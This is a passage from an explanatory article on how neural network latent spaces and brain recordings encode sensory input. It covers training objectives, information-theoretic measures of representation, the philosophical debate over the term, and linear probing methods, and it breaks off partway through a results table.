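# What the latent spaces of neural networks reveal about how sensory inputs are encoded

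## From a sensed signal to a latent space

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the kind of steps, and training on examples sets the numbers used in them. Between input and output, the network produces intermediate lists of numbers. When the input is a photograph, a sound or a touch sensor reading, these lists encode the sensory signal. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a latent space. The space is called latent, meaning hidden, because its coordinates are neither the input nor the output.

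Engineers study these spaces to find out what a network has extracted from its input. Neuroscientists study them because brains also turn light, sound and pressure into the activity of many small units, and a network is a rare case in which an experimenter can read every unit, repeat any input and cut any connection. A finding about a network may not hold for the brain, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in working out whether it does.

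### One image, layer by layer

Take a colour photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide. It enters a network as 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue brightness for every pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers. A layer is a set of units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and in many networks replaces a negative total by zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a whole layer this reads

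h = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of constants and h the list of activations, or activation vector.

In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights are used at every position in the picture. Each layer therefore outputs a stack of maps, called channels, each showing where one pattern occurs. *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018) lists 56 by 56 positions and 256 channels for an early stage, and 28 by 28 positions and 512 channels for the next. The early stage thus has 802,816 activations, over five times as many numbers as the photograph had, and the next has half as many. The layer diagram in *Inference of Recyclable Objects with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) shows 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels at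 the last stage. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers, and a final layer turns these into 1,000 scores, one for each category. Latent spaces are often reused for other tasks. To recognise recyclable objects, the 2021 project put new layers on top of the 2,048 numbers to choose among three classes instead.

Transformers are the other common design. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes one that cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches with sides of P pixels. With P = 16, the example photograph yields 196 patches. The paper's smallest model has 12 layers and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for every patch throughout, plus one extra vector that belongs to no patch. The vectors exchange information at each layer, and the final state of the extra vector represents the whole image.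 Anyone who analyses a layer must choose between the extra vector, an average over the patches, and all 197 vectors, so two studies of "the same layer" may be based on different representations.

If a layer has d units and we show the network n stimuli, we can write the layer's activations as a table X with n rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the activation of unit j for stimulus i. Each row represents one stimulus as a point in a d-dimensional latent space, and each column holds one unit's responses to all n stimuli. For 10,000 photographs and the averaged layer of ResNet-50, X is 10,000 by 2,048. Sounds and touches fit the same kind of table, since the arithmetic after the first layer no longer depends on the sensor. The columns have no labels, and most of the work of interpreting a latent space is finding out what they or their combinations represent.

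### What training changes

Training changes a network's weights and constants but not its architecture. Starting from random values, it runs a batch of examples through the network, scores the result with a single number (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number. After many thousands of repetitions, the weights are usually fixed, so the same image always produces the same activations. The training objective is the rule that defines the loss. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), the architecture determines what a network can compute, and the objective determines which of those computations training rewards.

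A layer can pass on, rearrange or lose information about the image, but it cannot add any that its input lacked. The training objective determines which information the network is penalized for losing.

A classifier's loss falls when the score of the correct category rises. Training therefore favours keeping features that help to tell a beagle from a basset through to the last layers. It doesn't favour keeping the colour of the carpet, though that may remain anyway because the loss seldom penalises keeping it. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, describe labels as prescribing in advance what counts as informative, and consider them too specialised for a representation that has to serve many tasks.

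Reconstruction needs no labels. An encoder f compresses the image x, a decoder g reconstructs it, and training minimises the average squared error ‖x − g(f(x))‖². The error is summed over pixels, so a large area of sky counts for more than a few whiskers. When f and g are linear, the best solution keeps the directions along which pixel values vary most, as in principal component analysis. These directions are poor for recognising things. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) filtered a set of small photographs before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy using only the directions with the most variance, which accounted for 90% of the total pixel variance, and 55% using only those with the least, which accounted for 20%. This conflict between reconstruction and recognition nearly vanished for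 pictures without backgrounds, so it is partly due to the clutter of natural scenes. They also found that networks with equal reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on a ten-category task, so the training objective does not fully determine the latent space.

Self-supervised prediction, which is behind many current vision models, takes its targets from the data itself. In joint embedding, training pushes the network to give nearly the same vector to two views of one thing, such as two crops of a photograph with altered colours. A further condition keeps the vectors of different things apart, since otherwise the network could satisfy the objective by giving every image the same vector. The vectors keep what the views share and tend to lose what differs between them. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* describes one star measured by two instruments, where the star's temperature,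 gravity and composition are kept while each instrument's noise and calibration are lost. The choice of views thus helps determine what the network encodes, as labels do in classification. Van Assel and colleagues proved for linear models that a classifier with enough labelled data learns to ignore irrelevant variation whatever alterations the training applies, whereas a self-supervised model, however much data it gets, does so only if the alterations sufficiently resemble that variation.

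A related method hides part of the image and trains the network to predict the latent vectors of the hidden part instead of its pixels. The shape of the hidden region affects what the network learns to encode. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained the same network on the same images and hid the same number of patches each time. A linear classifier reading the frozen activations picked the correct category out of 100 64.3% of the time when the hidden patches formed four solid blocks, but only 40.8% of the time when they were scattered at random. Their explanation is that the network can fill in a small gap from its surroundings, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent objects. Across eight mask shapes, pixel detail was generally harder to recover from the activations when they held more category information. The exception was horizontal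 strips, which reduced pixel detail without adding category information, and the theory does not explain why.

Making a model larger does not remove such conflicts. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a self-supervised vision model with seven billion weights. As in earlier large models, its description of individual patches deteriorated during long training, so they had to add a separate term to the objective to protect that local detail.

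### Receptors, tuning curves and populations

In an animal, the signal begins at receptors such as light-sensitive cells in the retina, hair cells in the inner ear and pressure-sensitive endings in the skin. Neurons carry it onward as spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. The best-studied route for recognising objects in primates runs from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the visual areas V1, V2 and V4, and then to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reports that each cortical area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it. Activity that varies with the image has spread through much of IT by about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. This sequence clearly resembles a neural network's stack of layers, but the brain also has many connections running backwards,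 and no neuron gives exactly the same response twice.

Neuroscientists traditionally describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which is its average response as a function of one property of the stimulus. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) takes its classic example from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to cats and found that many V1 neurons fire most at one orientation and progressively less as the edge turns away from it. The response of one such neuron isn't enough to identify the orientation. If the neuron prefers vertical edges, it responds the same way to a tilt of 20 degrees to the left as to one of 20 degrees to the right. A second neuron with a different preference resolves the ambiguity. If the two neurons' responses rise and fall as sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart while the edge rotates, plotting one response against the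 other traces a circle on which every orientation has its own point. The two neurons form a population code, meaning that their joint activity carries information that neither carries alone.

The population matters even more in higher visual areas. Most neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex respond to many different objects, yet DiCarlo and colleagues report that a weighted sum over a few hundred of them is enough to identify an object despite moderate changes in its position and size. The retina already holds that information, but successive areas must reformat it before a weighted sum can extract it.

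The table X also fits this case, with recorded neurons as columns and average responses over repeated showings as entries. But the d recorded neurons are now a tiny sample of the cells in an area, and the instrument partly determines which cells are included.

### What the recordings measure and miss

Electrodes in the tissue record spikes directly, with a precision better than a millisecond. Software must then assign each spike to a cell, and it can merge two neurons into one or miss a quiet one. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* also reports a bias towards large neurons that fire often. Calcium imaging uses a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium flows into an active cell. It can show a dense patch of identified cells, target one cell type and follow the same neurons for days. But it is slow, typically 1 to 30 frames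 a second, rarely reaches deeper than a millimetre, and registers spikes only indirectly.

These differences alter the measured tuning curves. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 recorded by electrodes, all from the visual cortex of mice that saw the same stimuli. The two methods agreed on which stimuli the cells preferred. Electrodes found a larger share of responsive cells, while imaging made the responsive cells look more selective, partly because the calcium signal exaggerates bursts of spikes and misses isolated ones. How sharply tuned the neurons in an area appear therefore depends partly on the recording method.

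Functional MRI, the usual method in humans, measures changes in blood oxygen rather than spikes. These changes follow neural activity by some seconds and are averaged over small blocks of tissue (voxels), each containing many thousands of neurons. The method covers the whole brain without surgery but blurs everything finer than a voxel. The strength of an area's response is also a poor guide to what its pattern of activity conveys. In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) showed people visual noise of varying fineness. The range of fineness that drove the overall response grew from two octaves (doublings) in V1 to five in the ventral temporal cortex, but the range that interfered with identifying a scene from the recorded activity did not widen.

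### Efficient coding

The oldest reason to expect a trained network and a brain to encode the world alike is efficient coding, an idea that *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) traces to Fred Attneave in the 1950s and Horace Barlow in the 1960s. A sensory system has a limited number of neurons, and every spike uses energy. Natural signals, however, are redundant. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. Barlow proposed that sensory neurons remove this redundancy, so that each one carries information the others do not. In a later variant, sparse coding, only a few neurons are active at a time. If the idea is right, a neural code should follow from the statistics of the sensory world, as *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007) argues, and a network trained on similar scenes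 could arrive at a similar code without being designed to copy the brain. The argument's weakness is that researchers do not all define "efficient" in the same way, as *The Computational Lens* (2023) observes.

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, apply one definition in a deep network. Each of its 11 layers applies fixed edge-like filters, then keeps only the combinations of filter outputs that vary most across natural images, without labels or a task. After 10,000 images, the early layers responded to edges and colours, and the late ones to textures and shapes. People who saw a group of images that a late channel favoured (or disfavoured) could pick out a matching group 87% of the time, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained with labels on the full ImageNet. The network also predicted human fMRI responses much better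 than its untrained version did. These results seem to conflict with Balestriero and LeCun's finding that high-variance directions are bad for recognition, but that finding concerned variance in pixels, whereas here each layer measures variance afresh in the filtered output of the layer below. When the team trained only the last layer, people's accuracy dropped to 60%. The results are good evidence that image statistics can build a hierarchy, but weaker evidence about its first step, because the designers supplied the edge filters.

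### Four claims

The claim that a layer "encodes the orientation of edges" can have several meanings, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

1. Information about orientation is present. Someone who knew only the activations could guess the orientation better than chance.

2. The information is used. Later steps depend on it, so that altering it changes what the system does. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a brain area into which activity merely spills over from a neighbour. An experimenter could read the feature there, and it would make no difference to the animal.

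3. Two systems arrange the information alike. Edges whose activation vectors lie close together in one system also lie close together in the other, whatever the individual units do.

4. Two systems compute alike, meaning that they get from input to output by corresponding steps. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, show how far this can come apart from similar arrangement. They trained a network to report both a simple and a complicated feature of its input, which it did without error. By a standard measure of similarity, its activations closely resembled those of a network trained on the simple feature alone, and hardly resembled those of a network trained on the complicated one.

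## What it means for activations to encode a feature

Testing whether a layer in a single network contains information, and whether the network uses it, requires exact definitions. Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality for neuroscience, but the definitions apply to networks with little change. In their notation, s is the feature of interest, n stands for other features of the stimulus or setting, r is the response and b is the behaviour that follows. For a network, r is an activation vector and b is the output.

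### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain one is about a variable before observing it. If x takes the value xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), then

H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a fair draw from eight objects has 3. The conditional entropy H(x|y) is the average uncertainty about x that remains after one has learned y. Mutual information is the reduction:

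I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y).

Mutual information is symmetric, so r provides as much information about s as s does about r. It is zero only if the two are statistically independent. A correlation coefficient can miss a relationship that mutual information captures. For example, if a unit responds strongly to edges tilted to either side and weakly to upright ones, the correlation between tilt and response may be zero even though the response depends on the tilt.

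### The four measures

Three of the definitions are ratios that run from 0 to 1:

- Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)
- Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)
- Invariance to n = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. If it is 1, an observer could infer the feature from the response without error. Specificity divides the same numerator by the entropy of the response, which gives the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for. Both terms have different meanings in medical testing. Invariance measures how little of the response's remaining variation the other features explain once the feature is fixed. It is 1 if they explain none of it.

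A response is functional for s if later processing gets its information about s from that response. This is a causal claim, so no formula based on the statistics of s, n and r can settle it.

Low specificity does not show whether the rest of the response is noise or a second feature. For example, let s and n be independent fair bits, and let a layer have two units, one that copies s and one that copies n. Then r = (s, n) and H(r) is 2 bits. Since r determines s, I(s;r) is 1 bit, so sensitivity is 1/1 = 1 and specificity is 1/2 = 0.5. If we fix s, 1 bit of variation remains in r and n determines all of it, so invariance is 1 − 1/1 = 0. Now suppose the second unit instead outputs a random fair bit, independent of s and n. Sensitivity and specificity stay at 1 and 0.5, because r still has 2 bits of entropy and shares 1 bit with s. But the remaining variation no longer depends on n, so invariance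 rises to 1.

Features can also interact. A unit that outputs 1 when exactly one of s and n is 1 computes XOR. Its sensitivity to each feature is 0, because knowing either bit alone leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. An experimenter who tested only one feature at a time would therefore conclude that the unit was unresponsive. But if n is known, the unit's output determines s exactly. Pohl and colleagues measure this with conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), which equals 1 here. They conclude that the unit represents the combination XOR(s, n) but neither s nor n individually. (Fixing the combination leaves no variation in the response, so the invariance formula becomes 0/0, which they count as 1.)

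Unlike a brain, a trained network without random steps produces exactly the same activations each time it is given the same image. Any variation in r that s does not explain must therefore come from other properties of the image, even if it looks like noise. If n included all of those properties, invariance would be 0 for any response that s did not completely determine. Calling a layer invariant therefore makes little sense without naming what it is invariant to, such as position or lighting. One direct test is to look for model metamers, which are physically different inputs that produce nearly the same activations.

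The scores also depend on the stimuli, because entropy depends on how often each value occurs. Pohl and colleagues cite recordings in which spike trains had higher specificity for natural sounds than for unnatural ones. Activations pose another problem because they are continuous, and entropy has no simple equivalent for measuring the total variability of continuous numbers. Researchers either sort the activations into bins, which introduces biases, or measure variance instead. In practice, they mostly estimate sensitivity by testing how well a probe predicts s from activations it was not trained on.

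### The ripe apple

All these measures can mislead when the analysis omits a relevant feature. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while a researcher records brain activity and searches for a response to ripeness. In their example, red apples are usually ripe and green ones usually unripe. If half the apples are ripe, colour matches ripeness in nine out of ten, and the recorded response r depends only on colour, then r removes 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about ripeness. A researcher who had noted only ripeness would report a sensitivity of 0.53 and believe they had found a response to ripeness.

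Adding colour to the analysis exposes the mistake. r is the same for all apples of one colour, so its conditional sensitivity to ripeness is 0. Among ripe apples, r still changes with colour, so its invariance to colour is also 0. But the researcher can calculate this only because colour and ripeness don't always match in the data. If every red apple were ripe and every green one unripe, no analysis of the data could separate the two features. This is why Pohl and colleagues recommend using a species that may be green when ripe. Even then, the conclusion covers only the features included in the analysis, and leaves out other candidates such as age or the colour of the packaging.

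The same difficulty has kept a dispute going for two decades. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items in view, but more dots usually also cover a larger area or form a denser cloud. In a 2002 study that Pohl and colleagues describe, the response still carried information about number when density, shape and covered area stayed the same. Later fMRI work found that the number that evoked the strongest response in a brain area shifted with the size of the items, which suggests a response to some mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues think both findings could be right if a population of neurons encodes several quantities together and later areas extract number alone when a task requires it.

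### Pixels and the retina

Raw pixels pose a problem for any definition based on information. No layer can add information that its input lacked (the data-processing inequality), so the pixels of a photograph are at least as sensitive to a dog's breed as any later layer. The same holds for the retina and the visual cortex, so if sensitivity were all that mattered, the retina would represent objects at least as well as the cortex does. Functionality does not exclude the retina either, since an animal that loses it can no longer recognise things by sight.

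Yet hardly anyone would say that the retina represents dogs. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) quotes a textbook that calls the output of the roughly 100 million photoreceptors a "bulky and awkward representation" of the visual world, from which it would be hard to identify a friend's face directly.

Specificity and invariance explain much of this intuition. ResNet-50 receives a photograph as 150,528 numbers, which at 8 bits each could hold about 1.2 million bits. Specifying which of 1,000 equally common categories the picture belongs to takes only about 10 bits. The pixels' true entropy is lower than 1.2 million bits because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but even if it were a tenth of that, the specificity would be below one in ten thousand. Invariance is poor too, because moving the dog a little changes many pixels. By contrast, Pohl and colleagues describe neural populations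 in the inferior temporal cortex that are highly specific to object category and invariant to features such as the object's orientation.

Pohl and colleagues allow a researcher to replace r with some relevant aspect of it, f(r). This is useful in the primary visual cortex, where the overall level of activity depends on contrast, but the activity of neurons relative to their tuning indicates orientation at any contrast. Ignoring the overall level leaves a response that is much more specific to orientation. In the two-unit example, keeping only the first unit raises specificity from 0.5 to 1. But if f could be any function, it could be an entire object classifier, and the pixels would then represent dogs with perfect specificity. Pohl and colleagues therefore require f to capture the variations that later stages use. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, argues that there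 is too little theory about which structures do the representing, and that answers range loosely over neurons, spikes and chemical processes.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four things one might want from an internal state: that it carry information, that the information be useful for the system's goals, that it be in a usable format, and that the system use it. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode but useless to a rat looking for food, until the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. The retina carries useful information about objects, but a weighted sum cannot extract it. Linear decoding, which means readout by a weighted sum, is the usual standard for a usable format. By that standard, a feature can be absent from the input and appear in the middle of a network. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to categorise objects,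 in which a linear decoder could recover an object's pose from intermediate layers but not from the input or the output layer.

Linear decoding is a sensible test of whether an artificial network encodes a feature, because every unit in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum. For brains, the test relies on a guess about how neurons read out information. Baker and colleagues note that it may be too strict, since single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, and also too lenient, since a neuron receives input from only a few of the cells that the decoder can use. Pohl and colleagues prefer to find out by experiment how the brain reads out information instead of assuming it.

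Whether a format is usable depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its contents only for those who have the key. A person's visual system can decode objects from retinal activity, so in one sense the retina represents objects for that person, though not for an outside observer with a linear decoder. The claim "this layer encodes object category" is therefore incomplete without specifying what kind of decoder can recover the category.

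### An area that nothing depends on

The retina fails the tests of specificity and invariance, but an area that merely receives spillover from a neighbour could pass both. Pohl and colleagues give this as an example of information without use. If the area mirrors its neighbour closely, all three ratios will be nearly the same in the two areas. Its activity will also predict behaviour, because the neighbour drives both the spillover and the animal's choice.

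Better statistics help only up to a point. One precaution is to keep the stimulus the same while the behaviour varies, so that the stimulus can't explain a match between neural activity and behaviour. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a flat projection of a transparent rotating cylinder, whose direction of rotation seems to switch. Activity in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of the visual cortex that responds to motion, predicted which direction the viewer would report. But an area that received spillover from MT would also have passed this test.

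Interventions can distinguish activity that encodes a feature from activity that merely spills over from elsewhere. In monkeys, electrically stimulating MT neurons that prefer a certain direction of motion biased the animals' reports towards that direction, and chemical lesions of the area impaired motion perception. Neither effect would be expected if MT's activity were mere spillover. The kind of effect also helps identify what an area represents. Stimulating the parietal area LIP changed how quickly the animals reported a given direction, which Pohl and colleagues take as evidence that LIP represents the strength of the evidence for a direction of motion. Such experiments are far easier in an artificial network, because one can overwrite any activation and rerun the remaining layers.

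### Whether to call it representation

Scientists often call a feature that they can decode from neural activity a representation, but the term is contested. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, the great majority of whom agreed that cognition involves representations. Participants read short accounts of experiments, such as one in which a brain area responded to pictures of faces, and rated six descriptions of the result. Neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the area responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it *represented* them. Learning that the area contributed to a wider network did not detectably change that answer. They were also unwilling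 to say that an area that normally responds to faces had misrepresented a house when it responded to one. Most philosophers think a representation must be capable of error, so a map can represent a city because it can be inaccurate, while smoke is only a sign of fire.

Lampinen and colleagues adopt a pragmatic view that avoids much of this. They count activity as representing a feature insofar as one can reliably decode the feature from it (sensitivity) and changing the activity changes behaviour in the expected way (functionality).

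One objection is that these two conditions do not determine what the activity represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with an example based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state occurs at the sight of a dog and also, in poor light, at the sight of a horse. The state might represent "a dog", in which case it is wrong when a horse causes it, or "a dog, or a horse in poor light", in which case it is always right. Its correlations with the world fit both descriptions. Mutual information does not detect errors of this kind. As Baker and colleagues note, someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side, although the activity in their visual system carries as much information as before.

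The usual reply is that a state's function determines what it represents. According to a theory associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a state represents dogs if it evolved to guide behaviour towards dogs. Networks did not evolve, but Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that learning from success and failure can also give a state its function. If so, training could make it an error for a classifier's "dog" state to activate in response to a horse. Two people may still describe the function differently, so what the state represents is likely to remain somewhat ambiguous.

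Lampinen and colleagues raise two further difficulties for their own view. The first is that experimenters intervene on patterns they have already found, and a strong intervention on one pattern can mask the contribution of others. A successful intervention therefore shows that a pattern matters, but not that it is the only one that does. The second is that failing to decode a feature does not show that the system lacks it. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting them at any step, so a system can use a feature systematically even though no simple decoder finds it. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, which is a reason to doubt that brains or ordinary networks do anything so extreme.

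Others want to stop using the word "representation" for neural activity. Lampinen and colleagues trace this position back to at least 1990, in the work of Walter Freeman and Christine Skarda. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a podcast discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), Luis Favela argued for eliminating the word, and the neuroscientist John Krakauer argued against using it for informational content. Krakauer accepts that people have mental representations, but he objects that a correlation between neurons and the world does nothing to explain them, and that using the same word for both makes it seem as if it does. He observed that researchers who study the stretch reflex seldom say that a muscle sensor "represents" the muscle's position, yet they use the word for the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex. Edouard Machery added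 that using the word makes scientists more likely to choose some kinds of model over others.

The philosopher Rosa Cao replied that the different uses are harmless as long as nobody conflates them. Frances Egan, also a philosopher, defended the word as a practical tool. The chain of causes from a fly to a frog's snapping tongue is very complicated, and saying that one state in the frog represents the fly picks out the part that matters for explaining how the frog catches it. It also lets us say when the frog made a mistake. But Egan holds that theorists always attribute content, meaning what a state represents, for their own purposes. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, objects that content plays a real part in neuroscientific explanations. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, considers the case for elimination premature because it assumes that the concept is legitimate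 only if it sorts neural activity cleanly into representations and everything else.

Krakauer's objection is strongest when scientists go from neural correlations to claims about thought or imagination. It is much weaker against claims about sensory coding, because we can restate them without the disputed word "represents". For example, "this layer represents orientation" becomes "a linear decoder recovers orientation from this layer at any contrast, and changing the layer's activity changes the output". Each part of that restatement needs its own experiment.

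## Probing: what a decoder can recover from a layer

Claims that a layer encodes orientation, position or category usually rest on probing. An experimenter freezes a trained network, records its activations for many labelled inputs, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations. The name goes back to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which found that a linear probe could separate image categories more easily at each successive layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place that paper among studies from 2015 onwards that looked for properties such as sentence length and grammatical category in activations. Neuroscientists were using the same method on recorded neurons by 2005, when a group that included James DiCarlo decoded the identity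 of objects from activity in monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT).

### How to fit a probe

Suppose we want to know whether the 2,048 activations in ResNet-50's averaged layer carry information about whether an object is in the left, middle or right third of the picture.

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that training the probe cannot change what the network encodes.
2. Run labelled images through the network and store the activation vector h for each one.
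3. Set some images aside for testing. Pictures of the same object should all go on one side of the split, since otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the object.
4. On the remaining images, fit y = softmax(Wh + b). Each row of W gives one class a score z, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, yₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct class. With three classes, that means fitting 6,147 numbers.
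5. Measure accuracy on the images set aside, and compare it with chance.
6. Repeat with a new probe for every layer.

For a continuous feature, such as horizontal position in degrees, the probe is a linear regression, w·h + b, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values.

The position in the text where a probe is applied can matter as much as the layer, and a probe in the wrong place can make a feature look absent. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) probed two language models as they reasoned through small grid mazes, and predicted which of four moves the model would make if it had to stop and answer. In one model, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, but at every layer it was 0.12 to 0.16 higher at positions where a separate readout found strong traces of direction words than at random positions.

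### Why most probes are linear

The pixels hold at least as much information about the image as any later layer, so a probe with unlimited power and data could only score the same or worse with depth. A linear probe can't reproduce the network's nonlinear computation, so its scores can rise with depth, and a rise shows that the network has made the feature easier to decode linearly.

XOR shows that a linear probe can fail to recover information that a layer contains. Let s be 1 if an object is in the left half of a picture and 0 if it is in the right half, and let n be 1 if it faces left and 0 if it faces right. The object faces the centre of the picture when exactly one of the two is 1. Suppose a layer has one unit for s and one for n. A linear probe for "faces the centre" needs a score, w₁s + w₂n + b, that is positive in exactly those cases. So w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, and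 adding them gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. But the score must not be positive when both units are 0 or both are 1, so b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both conditions, even though the two units determine whether the object faces the centre.

Suppose the next layer copies both units and adds a third, h₃ = max(0, s + n − 1), which is 1 only when s and n are both 1. The weighted sum s + n − 2h₃ then equals XOR in all four cases. The third unit adds no information, because it is computed from s and n, yet a linear probe that fails on the previous layer gets every case right on this one.

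A nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer of its own, could have solved the problem one layer earlier. Nonlinear probes often do better than linear ones. In the maze study, Dimofte and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.800 with a linear probe and 0.857 with a nonlinear one for the first model, and 0.507 and 0.626 for the second. Guessing would give 0.25. The extra accuracy might come from information that the network holds in a form that a linear probe can't read, or from computation that the probe does itself, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Some researchers recommend simple probes and others the most accurate one available, partly because they disagree about what to measure. The most accurate probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, while a linear probe tests whether that information is in a convenient format.

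The transformer's architecture also gives a reason to expect linear probes to work. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer's output layer computes weighted sums. If such a sum, w·h, extracts a feature, then two inputs with the same score can differ only in directions that w ignores. Whatever the output layer can extract about the feature therefore lies along a fixed direction. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division in an arithmetic where numbers wrap round at 97, and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network got about 95% of the answers right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

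The theorem assumes that a linear step reads the feature, so it covers less than the title suggests. For an image classifier, it explains why categories should be linearly decodable just before the output. It gives no reason to expect position to be linearly decodable there, since the output layer doesn't need it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in latent space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all the features they use this way, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them this way. A third, causal version adds that moving an activation vector along the direction changes the feature, so the same direction can be used both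 to measure the feature and to intervene on it.

The strong version is false. The survey lists as counterexamples language models that place the days of the week on a circle and a recurrent network that stores a symbol's position in concentric shells. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because success with one feature implies nothing about the next, and new models keep replacing the tested ones. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and dataset for every such claim.

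The definition of a feature can determine whether a linear probe finds it. Linear probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello identified stones as black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the labels were instead "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Colour is again an XOR, here of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. The first probes seemed to show a nonlinear code because they were trained to predict colour instead of ownership.

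Circular features need similar care. An edge tilted by 179 degrees is almost the same as one tilted by 0, so a regression that predicts the angle itself will fail near that point even if the layer encodes orientation perfectly. Doubling the angle and using two linear probes, one to predict its sine and one to predict its cosine, avoids the problem.

### From a good score to a claim about use

Even if a probe accurately predicts an object's position on new images, we need several more premises to conclude that the network encodes position for its own use. Each premise has its own test.

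1. *The activations really are related to position.* Held-out images and random labels test this.
2. *The probe relies on position and not on something that goes with it.* As with the apples' ripeness and colour, only stimuli in which the two vary independently can show this.
3. *Training put position into this format.* Probes on untrained networks and on the raw input test this.
4. *Later layers depend on the information.* The test is to remove it and see whether the output changes.
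5. *Later layers treat it as position.* Shifting the encoded position should change the output as moving the object would.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the random-label control in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary but fixed label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do that only by memorising each word's label, so a high score shows that it is powerful enough to memorise. They defined selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on this control task. Many studies now use a simpler variant that shuffles the real labels among the examples.

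Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, applied the shuffled version and the tests of the third premise to one problem. They gave eight language models engineering sketches as text, with the coordinates of every line and circle. One probe had to identify which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two shapes. Another had to classify the whole sketch by whether it had too few constraints to fix its shapes in place, the right number or too many. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, averaged over the classes.

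| What the classifier received | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Raw coordinates, linear | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Raw coordinates, nonlinear (boosted trees) | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Activations of untrained networks, linear | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
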